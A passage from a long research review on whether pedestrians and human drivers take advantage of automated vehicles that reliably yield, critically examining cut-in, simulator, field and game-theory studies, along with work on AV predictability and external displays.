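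People could therefore learn from their own experience to walk in front of slow shuttles, but a trial lasting a few weeks might end before they do. With fast cars, they would have to rely on the vehicles' reputation or on seeing others step out safely, and a single well-publicised death could undo that confidence. Hulse notes that the death of a pedestrian hit by an AV in Arizona in 2018 may have made people more fearful for a while.

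A pedestrian who always waits for the AV to pass also learns very little, because they don't find out whether it would have stopped. Someone has to step out first, so play also serves a more serious purpose. The two men who jumped in front of the shuttle in Trikala had no need to cross just then, but they and anyone watching learned a little more about what it would do. People can learn the same thing without taking a risk if an AV stops for them while they are still on the pavement.

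Learning can also make people more careful. Someone who sees a robotaxi drive past a person on a crosswalk, as Fowler did, learns not to count on the next one stopping. What people learn can also go out of date, because a software update can change how readily a company's whole fleet yields. Pedestrians used to the old behavior might then dangerously misjudge what the cars will do.

Researchers could detect learning without identifying individual pedestrians by filming the same crossings before robotaxis arrive and every few months afterwards. They would record how often people go first in front of each kind of vehicle and how much room they leave. If pedestrians became bolder towards robotaxis but not towards human drivers, at similar speeds and distances, that would be strong evidence that they were taking advantage of the robotaxis. If they became equally bold towards both, the more likely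 causes would be a change in the street or in local custom, or a habit learned around robotaxis and carried over to cars whose drivers might not stop.

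## Do human drivers take advantage of automated vehicles?

Drivers can learn the same things about AVs as pedestrians, and they have less to lose by acting on them. A pedestrian who wrongly trusts an AV to stop may die, while a driver who pulls out too close in front of one at city speeds will probably face only a damaged bumper and an insurance claim. If that counts as a loss of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, a driver who saves 10 seconds can accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AV fails to brake. A pedestrian who saves the same 10 seconds but stands to lose a million can accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance.

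The clearest opportunity to take advantage of AVs is the cut-in, a lane change into a short gap directly ahead of another vehicle. The vehicle behind can brake to make room or hold its speed to deter the other driver. If neither yields, they collide, so this is also a game of chicken. The vehicle behind normally has priority because it is already in the lane, so a driver who cuts in only in front of AVs is exploiting them.

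### Cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars

Waymo publishes recordings from its cars' sensors, which track both the AV and the surrounding traffic. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used 25,906 of these recordings, each 9.1 seconds long, from highways and main roads. They used software to find cars that changed lanes less than 25 metres ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 cut-ins ahead of the AV and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of the AV. Most studies of pedestrians lacked a comparison with human drivers in the same traffic.

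They measured the gap at the moment the car entered the lane, from its rear bumper to the front bumper of the vehicle behind.

| | Ahead of the AV | Ahead of human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
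| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers left the AV about 2 metres less room, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The higher speeds do not fully explain it. When Alhuraish and colleagues kept only the cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was 7.51 metres for the 291 cut-ins ahead of the AV and 9.25 metres for the 1,007 ahead of human drivers. The difference looks larger when measured in time. Going by the medians, the AV was about 0.6 seconds behind the car that cut in, and a human driver was about 1 second behind.

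The pattern reverses below 5 metres, where the AV had proportionally fewer gaps. This doesn't fit well with the idea that drivers exploit AVs, because a guarantee of braking would be most useful in the tightest gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's reliable braking prevents such short gaps from persisting. They measured the gap at the instant the other car crossed the line, so this could be right if the AV starts to slow before then. Measurement error could also contribute. The sensors are on the AV, so they probably locate two other cars 75 metres away less accurately than a car right in front, and errors would produce more gaps between the other cars that appear very short or very long.

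### Is the shorter gap more dangerous?

Alhuraish and colleagues treat any gap under 10 metres as an elevated risk. By that standard, 68% of the cut-ins ahead of the AV were risky, compared with 52% of those ahead of human-driven vehicles. But a short gap is much less dangerous if it is growing. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the AV, the AV was not catching up with the car in front, and usually that car was pulling away. At the median speed advantage, a gap of 7.58 metres grows to about 9.5 metres within a second. The median gap ahead of human-driven vehicles grows more slowly, so the two gaps would be equal after about 2.3 seconds if nobody changed speed.

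The AV was gaining on the other car in only 61 of the 706 cases, so the paper is wrong to describe the larger speed difference as a higher closing speed and to take it as a sign that drivers expect the AV to accommodate them. A driver who is going faster than the vehicle behind needs less room, whether or not that vehicle is automated. In the 61 cases, the median time to a collision at constant speed was 10.2 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds for human-driven vehicles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

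One of the 61 is a cut-in that the paper presents as representative. It illustrates a dangerous cut-in well, but it isn't typical. The driver braked while moving over, the gap shrank from 12 metres to 5, and at the worst moment the AV was 1.1 seconds from hitting the car.

Some of the other figures are odd. Alhuraish and colleagues define "minimum distance" as the smallest separation during the whole lane change, so it can't be larger than the gap at entry. Yet for lane changes ahead of the AV, the median minimum distance is 12.10 metres, while the median gap at entry is 7.58 metres. The difference is about a car's length, so the software may have measured minimum distance between the vehicles' centres instead of their bumpers. The median lane change also took only 0.6 seconds, just above the software's half-second minimum. Lane changes usually take several seconds. Someone should check a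 sample of the 3,878 events by eye before anyone relies on a difference of 2 metres.

A more basic problem is that the data contain only the gaps that drivers took. Suppose every driver accepts any gap over 5 metres, no matter what vehicle is behind it. Suppose also that the acceptable gaps exceed this minimum by an average of 3.7 metres ahead of AVs and 6.6 metres ahead of other cars, with the excess exponentially distributed. The median accepted gaps would then be about 7.6 and 9.6 metres, almost exactly as observed, even though no driver treated the AV differently. To rule this out, researchers would need to know which gaps drivers saw and rejected. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the AV's following distance may affect the gaps available.

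Drivers might also exploit AVs by cutting in front of them more often. In about 65 hours of recordings, someone cut in ahead of the AV roughly every five and a half minutes. There were 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human-driven vehicles, but each recording has one AV and may have many other cars. Without a count of those cars, it is impossible to tell whether drivers are more likely to cut in front of an AV or a human-driven vehicle.

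### Exploitation or good judgement?

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps, which could both be true. Drivers may be deliberately exploiting AVs, taking gaps they wouldn't take in front of an attentive human driver because they know an AV won't speed up to close the gap. They may also have accurately updated their sense of risk, perhaps without noticing. If an AV brakes more reliably than a person, the same gap is safer in front of it.

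Both explanations assume that the driver relies on the AV to brake, but most of these cut-ins required little braking. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the median AV slowed by 2.42 km/h and the median human-driven vehicle by 1.42 km/h. A driver who cuts in at a higher speed and slows the AV by 1 km/h more than they would slow a human driver has taken little advantage of it.

Waymo's cars also differ from the cars around them in both their automated appearance and the way they drive. A field test in the Netherlands changed only the appearance. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had 18 men drive their own cars on a straight road near Rozenburg and encounter a Toyota Prius. (This Soni is not the one who tested OpenPodcar2.) The same professional driver drove the Prius in every run. In some runs, it had a fake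 lidar on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

In each run, the participant waited in a car park beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He held up a hand and lowered it when he would no longer pull out in front of the Prius. This gave his critical gap, the shortest gap he would accept. Critical gaps were significantly shorter when the Prius looked automated. Since the driving was the same, the participants must have been responding to what they believed about AVs.

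Before the last three runs with the "AV", the researchers gave each participant a written description of it. Those who read that it drove very safely and could accurately predict what others would do then shortened their average critical gap from 8.82 seconds to 7.59. Those who read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings hardly changed theirs, from 6.72 seconds to 6.54. So reputation can affect how much room drivers leave, and it must also affect pedestrians who have not seen thousands of AVs stop. However, the groups had only nine and eight members, and the difference between them was not significant before or after they read the descriptions.

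The participants never pulled out at the moment they chose, so a wrong choice had no consequences for them. They had also seen photographs of the two versions of the Prius and been told how to distinguish them, which would have let many of them guess what the experiment was about. The gaps were also not aggressive, since 7 to 9 seconds at 40 km/h is 75 to 100 metres, enough that the Prius would hardly have had to slow down.

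A later part of each run is closer to real exploitation because the participants were actually driving. The Prius slowed down to encourage them to overtake, and they pulled back in front of it with a shorter headway when it looked automated. Soni and colleagues describe a German driving-simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues (2019) in which 17 people in a hurry were also more likely to accept a gap at a junction if the approaching car was an AV.

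Researchers have more often studied how closely people drive behind AVs. *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023) reports that people in a simulator followed the car ahead more closely as the share of AVs in traffic rose. Following closely may be unwise, but the driver behind takes no priority from anyone, so this is better evidence that people adjust to the traffic around them than that they exploit AVs. In a Chinese field test that Soni and colleagues also describe, drivers who believed in AVs followed them more closely than they followed human-driven cars, while sceptics kept further back.

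### When the automated vehicle doesn't simply yield

An experiment at Delft University of Technology did the reverse of the Dutch field test. It changed how the other car drove but didn't tell participants that the car was automated. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, put 20 drivers, two at a time, in a virtual reality simulation of a motorway with a merging lane. They told each pair that they would meet only each other, but software controlled the other car in half the trials. The software predicted how the human driver would respond to each action it might take and chose its own action accordingly, and it did not always yield.

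Drivers joining from the slip road merged ahead of the other car less often when it was automated. They also looked at it longer and felt safe less often. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently, and many described the automated ones as hard to predict or aggressive. Five of the 13 said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. Seven became more cautious, including one who "was much more careful around the green and grey cars" and let them go first.

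This fits the earlier argument that people can exploit an AV because they can count on it to yield, not because a computer is driving. But human drivers may have given this AV more room because it drove badly. It was involved in 11 of the 14 collisions, although the difference in collision rates was not significant, and Scarì and colleagues left the collisions out of the rest of their analysis. The simulated cars also had no rear-view mirrors, which are important when merging. Other software might have produced quite different results.

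Differences between manufacturers also appear on real streets. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2,600 encounters recorded by Waymo and Lyft at junctions where every approach has a stop sign, so neither driver has automatic priority. Human drivers went first in 190 of 474 encounters with a Waymo AV (40%) and in 283 of 496 with a Lyft AV (57%). The figures don't include who reached the junction first, so they can't show who took whose turn.

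Rahmani and colleagues looked for drivers who had pushed in by calculating, ten times a second, which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their current speed. A driver who was on course to arrive second but went first may have sped up or forced the other vehicle to wait. The researchers concluded that human drivers did this more often to Lyft's AVs than to Waymo's, and attributed the difference to Lyft's more conservative driving.

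The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. For each company, the researchers compared encounters in which the human went first with those in which the AV did. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference for crossing vehicles was 0.13 with Waymo's AVs and 0.18 with Lyft's. For merging vehicles, it was 0.15 and 0.25. Only Lyft's differences were statistically significant, and overwhelmingly so. Since the two companies' differences were similar in size, the large gap in significance must come largely from the Lyft tests using many more data points.

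Rahmani and colleagues also worked out how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to avoid a collision, and treated this as a sign of how selfishly the first had behaved.

| Who went first, and who followed | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 0.53–0.58 m/s² | 0.59–0.61 m/s² |
| Human, then AV | 0.38–0.39 m/s² | 0.54–0.65 m/s² |
| AV, then human | 0.69–0.89 m/s² | 0.85–0.88 m/s² |

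Each range covers the averages for crossing and merging. Lyft's AVs had to brake harder than Waymo's, which Rahmani and colleagues interpret as a sign that drivers bullied them. But human drivers in the Lyft recordings had to brake about as hard for one another, so they seem to have treated Lyft's AVs much as they treated each other. People had to brake hardest when an AV went first, so on this measure the AVs were more aggressive than the human drivers. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that people braked late in these cases because they were unsure whether the AV was yielding. All of these averages are well below the 2.5 metres per second squared of an ordinary comfortable stop.

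Lyft's AVs were slow to get going. After a human driver had crossed, a Lyft AV took an average of 7.35 seconds to reach the point where their paths met, compared with 4.68 seconds for a human driver. A driver who goes ahead of a car that seems reluctant to move may be impatient, or may only be trying to end a mutual hesitation that delays them both.

### Exploiting a machine for money

On the road, a driver's willingness to exploit a machine is hard to separate from a belief that it will brake. Researchers can separate the two in laboratory games by telling people what the machine has already done. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI agents to cooperate as much as humans did, but cooperated less with the AI agents than with humans. The study included nine experiments, using four classic games and a new one, according to the abstract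 published by the NOMIS Foundation.

The Trust game shows the effect most clearly. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, worth real money, or trust the second player to decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and a selfish outcome of 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. The first player has already cooperated by then, so a second player who takes the 100 points is not misjudging what the first will do.

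In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared the earlier American results with new ones from Japan. The table gives the share of second players who chose the equal split.

| | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

Americans were less than half as likely to reward cooperation from a machine as from a human. Most of the second players (83%) had predicted that the AI would cooperate, so they were not more suspicious of it. Americans who had exploited an AI agent also felt little remorse, rating their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

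The researchers' claim that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan is too strong. The difference there was 10 percentage points in the same direction as in the United States. It could have been chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate real effect. The evidence is much better that the effect is weaker in Japan.

The moral difference between people and machines may be smaller on the road than in these games. Taking everything from an AI agent in a game does not obviously deprive a person of anything, but cutting in front of an AV often delays passengers, just as it would with an ordinary car. Drivers could also crash if they wrongly expect an AV to give way, a physical risk that players don't face. The American results suggest that some drivers would feel free to take advantage of an AV if they were sure it would give way, but they don't show how many drivers would be sure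 enough to try.

Karpus and colleagues give a traffic example in which two cars meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. They model it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does. If both drivers push on, they have to stop and sort out the deadlock, whereas in chicken they would crash. The Trust game more closely matches a driver cutting in ahead of an AV that is certain to brake, because the AV has in effect already cooperated.

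In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 experiments, warns that AVs will create traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them join the traffic.

### How cut-ins could slow traffic down

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much capacity a road might lose if drivers exploited AVs. It treats each cut-in as a Stackelberg game, in which the driver who wants to cut in moves first and the vehicle behind responds. The driver knows that an AV will brake, so the risk of a conflict does little to discourage cutting in. If the vehicle behind has a human driver, the driver cutting in assumes it will keep going and needs a bigger gap.

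Each kind of vehicle therefore has its own critical gap, and drivers take the gaps between the two values only from AVs. To estimate how common such gaps are, let *ρ* be the number of vehicles per metre of lane and *L* the length of a vehicle. The average gap is then (1 − *ρL*)/*ρ*. Song assumes that gaps vary exponentially around this average, so the share of gaps longer than *g* is *e*^(−*λg*), where

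*λ* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρL*)

If the critical gap is *a* for an AV and *b* for a human-driven vehicle, the share of gaps that drivers take only from AVs is

*e*^(−*λa*) − *e*^(−*λb*)

Suppose there are 30 vehicles per kilometre, each 5 metres long. They occupy 150 metres of every kilometre, leaving 850 metres for 30 gaps that average about 28 metres, so *λ* is 0.0353. If the critical gaps are 8 metres for an AV and 15 metres for a human-driven vehicle, about 75.4% of gaps are long enough to take from an AV and 58.9% from a human-driven vehicle. Drivers would therefore take about 16.5% of gaps only from AVs.

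Exploitation also requires a human driver to cut in and an AV to cut in front of. If a share *m* of vehicles is automated and traffic is randomly mixed, the chance of that pairing is *m*(1 − *m*). It is highest, at 25%, when half of vehicles are automated. It falls to 9% when a tenth or nine-tenths are, because there are then few AVs to exploit or few human drivers to exploit them. In the example, when half of vehicles are automated, drivers would find an AV with an exploitable gap in about 4% of pairings.

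Song then treats each aggressive cut-in as though it added vehicles to the road, because the vehicle behind brakes and the disturbance spreads backwards. With half the vehicles automated, simulated capacity fell from about 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300, or 7%. Capacity was lowest when about 45% of vehicles were automated, and exceeded that of all-human traffic only when more than 85% were.

The product *m*(1 − *m*) is largest at 50%, but the low point is at 45%. It probably comes earlier because Song's AVs are also more selective about their own lane changes, so ordinary lane-changing disrupts traffic less as they replace human drivers. The loss depends heavily on how long each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic. Song assumed 20 seconds. The loss was about 1% with 5 seconds and about 9% with 25.

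### What the model assumes

Song presents a proof that the probability of exploitation is greater than zero. But the model assumes that the critical gap for cutting in front of an AV is smaller than the gap drivers need for a regular lane change. If gaps of every size occur, some must fall between those two values, so the proof only restates the assumption and can't be evidence that real drivers exploit AVs.

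Song also tried to derive the critical gaps by simulating one driver's decision, which produced 12 metres for an AV and 23 metres for a human-driven vehicle. This is a little better, but the simulation assumes a driver who is certain that the AV will brake and that the human will not. Human drivers do brake for cars that cut in, as the Waymo recordings show.

The result is sensitive to the choice of gaps. The table applies the same formula to several pairs of values, still with 30 vehicles per kilometre.

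| Source of the two gaps | Shorter gap | Longer gap | Share of gaps between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8 m | 15 m | 16.5% |
| Song's simulated driver | 12 m | 23 m | 21% |
| Song's traffic simulation | 10 m | 30 m | 36% |
| Medians from Alhuraish and colleagues | 7.58 m | 9.57 m | 5% |

The medians in the last row aren't critical gaps, since half the drivers accepted smaller gaps, and the difference between the medians may not reflect exploitation. But they are the only figures here from real traffic, and the share they give is about a seventh of the share in Song's traffic simulation.

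That simulation also leaves out aggressive cut-ins between human drivers. Song's full formula includes them, but the version used to calculate capacity adds friction only when a human driver cuts in front of an AV. All-human traffic is therefore modeled as having no aggressive cut-ins, so adding almost any number of AVs makes traffic look worse.

Including the missing cut-ins changes the result considerably. Suppose, following Song's figures, that a cut-in is disruptive if the gap is under 30 metres, and that drivers accept gaps of 10 metres ahead of an AV and 23 metres ahead of a human driver. At 30 vehicles per kilometre, 36% of gaps ahead of AVs then allow a disruptive cut-in, compared with about 10% of gaps ahead of human drivers. After accounting for how often human drivers meet AVs and each other, the share of pairings that allow a disruptive cut-in is 9.7% in all-human traffic and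 peaks at 12.2% when about 31% of vehicles are automated. When AVs make up more than about 62% of vehicles, the share is lower than with no AVs.

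## Can people on the street predict what an automated vehicle will do?

Song's drivers and Millard-Ball's pedestrians can exploit an AV only if they can forecast what it will do. An engineer may call an AV predictable because its software always responds to the same sensor readings with the same action, but people at a crossing may still be unable to tell what it will do. Pedestrians care about whether they can forecast the action from the pavement and whether it matches what drivers in their town usually do.

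### How a fixed rule can look random

Suppose an AV's software estimates the chance that a person at the kerb is about to cross, and the AV yields whenever the estimate is above 30%. A woman who glances at the road gets an estimate of 31%, and the car stops. A man standing in the same place with his phone gets 29%, and the car drives past. The car follows the same rule both times, but neither pedestrian can see the estimate or knows the threshold. If 60% of the people who stand there get an estimate above 30%, people who live nearby see the car stop for some pedestrians and not for others, with no obvious reason for the difference.

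Milwaukee's drivers are easier to predict than this AV. They yielded in 16% of encounters, so a pedestrian who always guesses that the driver will keep going is right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for one who always guesses that this AV will stop.

With a threshold of zero, the AV would stop for everyone at the kerb. Neighbours could learn to predict this within days, but it would break the local custom that cars go first. Anyone waiting at the kerb for a friend would have to wave the AV on, and a driver behind who expected it to keep moving might run into it.

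When a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, people on the street could not always see why a Waymo car had stopped. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), a car will occasionally also "request a confirmation check". From the pavement, a car waiting for that confirmation looks the same as one waiting its turn. Waymo said its cars got through 7,000 dark signals, but some froze and caused traffic jams.

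Local custom is a separate problem because it varies from town to town, while the software may not. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo can expand faster because software developed in one city increasingly works in the next. A visitor who knows robotaxis from home may therefore find them easier to predict than the local drivers, while residents may find that they don't drive as people there expect. In the same article, AV safety researcher Philip Koopman warns that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is then prone to overconfidence. If Koopman is right, watching a hundred ordinary encounters does little to help someone predict what the vehicle will do in an unusual one. Waymo replies that such cases are becoming rarer as it expands.

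### What people read from an approaching car

Drivers and pedestrians seldom signal to each other, so having nobody at the wheel of an AV removes less communication than one might expect. In the studies Hulse cites, people used explicit signals in only 3 to 4% of encounters. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic* (Lee, Madigan and Giles, 2021) reports the same pattern at several sites. Pedestrians who answered the study's questionnaire after crossing said they relied more on how the car moved than on cues from the driver.

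*Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (Uttley, Lee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which pedestrians nodded, gestured or otherwise signalled before crossing in 15% of cases and looked at the approaching car in more than 90%. Looking also helps the driver. In the 66 encounters that Uttley and colleagues observed in a Leeds station car park, uncertainty was greatest when the pedestrian didn't look, and drivers then slowed without quite stopping. Signals can mislead, since a honk that expresses anger in some countries is often a friendly greeting in China.

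People therefore depend mainly on the car's movement, and they are fairly good at noticing when it brakes. *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* (Sripada, 2020) reviews one experiment in which only 4% of participants missed the braking altogether and another in which people recognised it in 75% of trials. They noticed it soonest when the car was already slow, braked hard and started braking late.

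Geometry probably explains part of this. As a car approaches, its image in the pedestrian's eye grows at a rate proportional to the car's speed divided by the square of its distance. At the same speed, the image grows about six times as fast at 20 metres as at 50, so a change in speed is much easier to see from close up.

Pedestrians feel most comfortable crossing when a driver brakes early, slows down a lot and stops well short of the crosswalk, but this kind of braking tends to be the hardest to see. Braking both early and hard avoids this problem. In an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues (2019), which Sripada also describes, such braking led people to start crossing sooner. Exaggerating the dip of the car's nose had little effect, and participants disliked it.

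Where a car stops is another cue. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that pedestrians start crossing earlier when a yielding car approaches slowly and when it stops further from the crossing. A car that stops ten metres back on an empty road has probably stopped for the pedestrian, whereas one that stops a metre from the crosswalk may have braked at the last moment for some other reason.

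### Motion that gives the decision away

Dragan and colleagues (2013) distinguished robot motion that people expect from robot motion that reveals intent. Motion is expected if an onlooker who knows the robot's goal would predict it, and it reveals intent if an onlooker who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. For example, people expect a robot arm reaching for one of two cups to go straight to it. If the arm swings wide of the other cup, the path looks odd, but people can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for.

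For a car, the smooth, gentle stop of a good chauffeur is the expected movement, and early, hard braking is the revealing one. To see the difference, suppose that 16% of cars yield, as in Milwaukee. Suppose that 80% of the cars that will yield start braking gently 40 metres away, and that 10% of the others do too, because they are slowing for a bump or a turning. A pedestrian who sees gentle braking should put the chance that the car will yield at

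(0.16 × 0.8) / (0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.1) = 60%

If the yielding cars brake hard instead, and only 1% of the others brake hard at that distance, the chance that a car braking hard is yielding is 94%. By the crossing rule worked out earlier, that still leaves far too much doubt to walk in front of a moving car. But the pedestrian can get ready and set off as the car stops instead of a few seconds later.

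Sripada tested a less natural signal, in which the AV drifted sideways in its lane by 0.4 to 1.2 metres. In an online experiment with usable data from 638 participants, people watched 28 videos of an approaching AV and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. For some groups, a drift towards the pedestrian meant that the AV would yield, and for others a drift away did. In every group, people were more willing to cross when the AV drifted in the direction that meant yielding.

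Drifting therefore seems to have no strong meaning of its own, and people may simply have learned the code they were given. That would work well for a single manufacturer. But if two manufacturers used opposite codes on the same street, a drift would mean that people could cross in front of one company's cars and should not cross in front of the other's.

### Signs on the outside of the car

A display can replace this guesswork with words or lights. Some show what the car is doing, such as "Braking", and others show an instruction to the pedestrian, such as "Walk". Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, where 45 people in virtual reality crossed a four-lane street in front of AVs that sometimes yielded. The margin in the table is the time between a pedestrian leaving the path of a near-lane car and the car arriving there.

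| Cars with a display | Average wait before crossing | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6–8.9 s | 1.7–1.8 s |
| Far lane only | 9.1–9.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Both lanes | 13.4–15.0 s | 1.2–1.9 s |

Displays in one lane saved people 2 to 4 seconds but reduced their safety margin. With displays in both lanes, people waited longer than with no displays and still had a smaller safety margin, so they spent the extra time reading the displays.

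The worst results came when a yielding car in the far lane displayed "Walk" while the car in the near lane, which had no display, did not yield. The sign misled 24 of 45 participants (53%), compared with five (11%) when it read "Braking". "Braking" plainly refers to one car, whereas "Walk" sounds like permission to cross the street. Participants still rated "Walk" and "Stop" as more useful and satisfying.

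The researchers counted someone as "misled" if they looked at the near-lane car and waited for less time than people typically did without the far-lane display. This doesn't mean that half of the pedestrians walked into danger. Still, the measure seems meaningful, because the people it identified had more serious conflicts (margins below 1.5 seconds) with near-lane cars.

The experiment also found signs of over-reliance. Participants who trusted AVs or displays more had more serious conflicts in the near lane, while those who knew more about displays had fewer. All the participants were in their twenties and 35 of them studied or worked in transport, so other people might do better or worse.

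Earlier studies disagree about how much displays help. Uttley and colleagues cite one in which three display designs made no difference to how quickly people decided to cross, and the car's speed and braking mattered more. In two studies that Sripada cites, a display made people willing to cross before the car had begun to slow. Crossing that early saves time if the display is right, but the pedestrian can't first check the display against the car's movement.

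A display on one car can also change how people respond to cars without one. Ye and colleagues, in their paper on an experiment with automated trucks, cite a German virtual reality study in which 51 people crossed earlier and felt safer when AVs had displays. When only some AVs had displays, people became more cautious in front of those without them. They may have taken the missing message as a sign that the AV would not yield.

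### Vehicles that did not give way

The first automated shuttles on Oslo's waterfront would have been hard to predict even with a display, because they often failed to yield when they should have. De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022) filmed two shuttles there from May to November 2019 for *Interact or counteract?*. The shuttles had a top speed of 18 km/h and carried a steward. The law required them to yield at pedestrian crossings, but they failed to do so in 20 of 78 encounters (26%) at one junction and in 16 of 32 (50%) at a crossing beside the cruise terminal. They also cut across cyclists in 38% of the right turns in which they should have given way.

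In eight-hour samples from the same two places, human drivers failed to yield to pedestrians in 31% and 50% of encounters. The shuttles therefore obeyed the law about as often as human drivers and were no easier to predict. At the cruise terminal, a pedestrian guessing whether a shuttle would yield would have been right about half the time. With only 32 encounters there, the shuttles' true rate of failing to yield could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

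These failures are relevant to Millard-Ball's prediction. The coders recorded only 21 ignorant or aggressive acts towards the shuttles among several thousand interactions. De Ceunynck and colleagues suggest that people didn't learn to take advantage of the shuttles' defensive driving because it was inconsistent.

Although the shuttle did not yield dependably at crossings, it slowed or stopped whenever anything entered the protective zone around it. The operator reported that one cyclist rode close past it almost every day for a while, forcing it to stop. People can exploit an AV if they know it won't hit them, even if they don't know whether it will stop for someone waiting at the kerb.

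Geoffrey Fowler's experience at the San Francisco crosswalk fits the same pattern. In the extract quoted by Planetizen, he describes stepping out and then waiting to see whether the Waymo would stop. Software that predicts whether a pedestrian will cross may classify someone who does this as letting the car go first. Each side would then be waiting for a sign from the other, and the car, still moving, would go through.

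*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation from the same year. CNN used government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos that documented hundreds of incidents, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco residents reported close calls involving schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo answered that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which can be true even if the reports are accurate. Complaints show what kinds of surprise occur, but not how often a robotaxi fails to yield, because people don't usually report encounters that go well.

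Pedestrians may not trust an automated vehicle to stop, even when it does so in time. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, Ben Fisher, just as a Waymo robotaxi was pulling away from a stop sign. Fisher rushed forward with the stroller to get between the car and his daughter, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He said that the car seemed to have detected them and displayed a yielding signal, but that he hadn't waited to see whether it would stop.

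Waymo says the car had detected them both and stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. The two accounts differ over whether the child was in danger. If Waymo's account is correct, the car behaved safely and displayed the right message, but a father a few metres away still couldn't rely on it.

### Stopping without yielding

A stationary AV can be as hard to interpret as a moving one. Barry Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem. *Walking with Robots* (2026) explains that the car blocks the road and leaves people unsure whether it has stopped for somebody.

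Brown's team studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes an example in which a family of four stands at the kerb where there is no crossing. A driverless car slows down and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. As the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. Enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, so the videos can't show how common such encounters are. The cars have also changed since 2023.

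Brown has seen similar trouble between vehicles at American four-way stops. According to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), AVs take a long time to decide whether to go, sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, and then stop again. Human drivers read a small forward movement as a claim to go next, so to them an AV that starts and then stops has made that claim and withdrawn it.

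Long hesitation also changes the game. In the original payoff table, each side lost 2 seconds when both hesitated, which was better than yielding and losing 4. De Ceunynck and colleagues think most encounters are closer to a Leader game, in which people would rather give way than be stuck in a stalemate. If each side instead loses 11 seconds when both hesitate, as the family at the kerb did, and the other payoffs stay the same, each side goes with probability 11/107, or about 10%, in the mixed equilibrium, up from 1/49. Both then go in about one encounter in 95, compared with one in 2,401.

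Real people don't follow the mixed equilibrium closely, but the direction of the change is plausible. The longer a standoff lasts, the more tempted each side is to go, and both may lose patience at the same time. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which pedestrians accepted shorter gaps the longer they had waited.

A pedestrian in front of an AV may find its caution easy to predict, but that caution can surprise the driver behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's crashes and found that most involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and that Waymo's own mistakes were almost always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway. In Denver in August 2026, an empty Waymo suddenly stopped in the street and three human-driven vehicles collided behind it. Police blamed a driver for following too closely.

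### When the pattern changes

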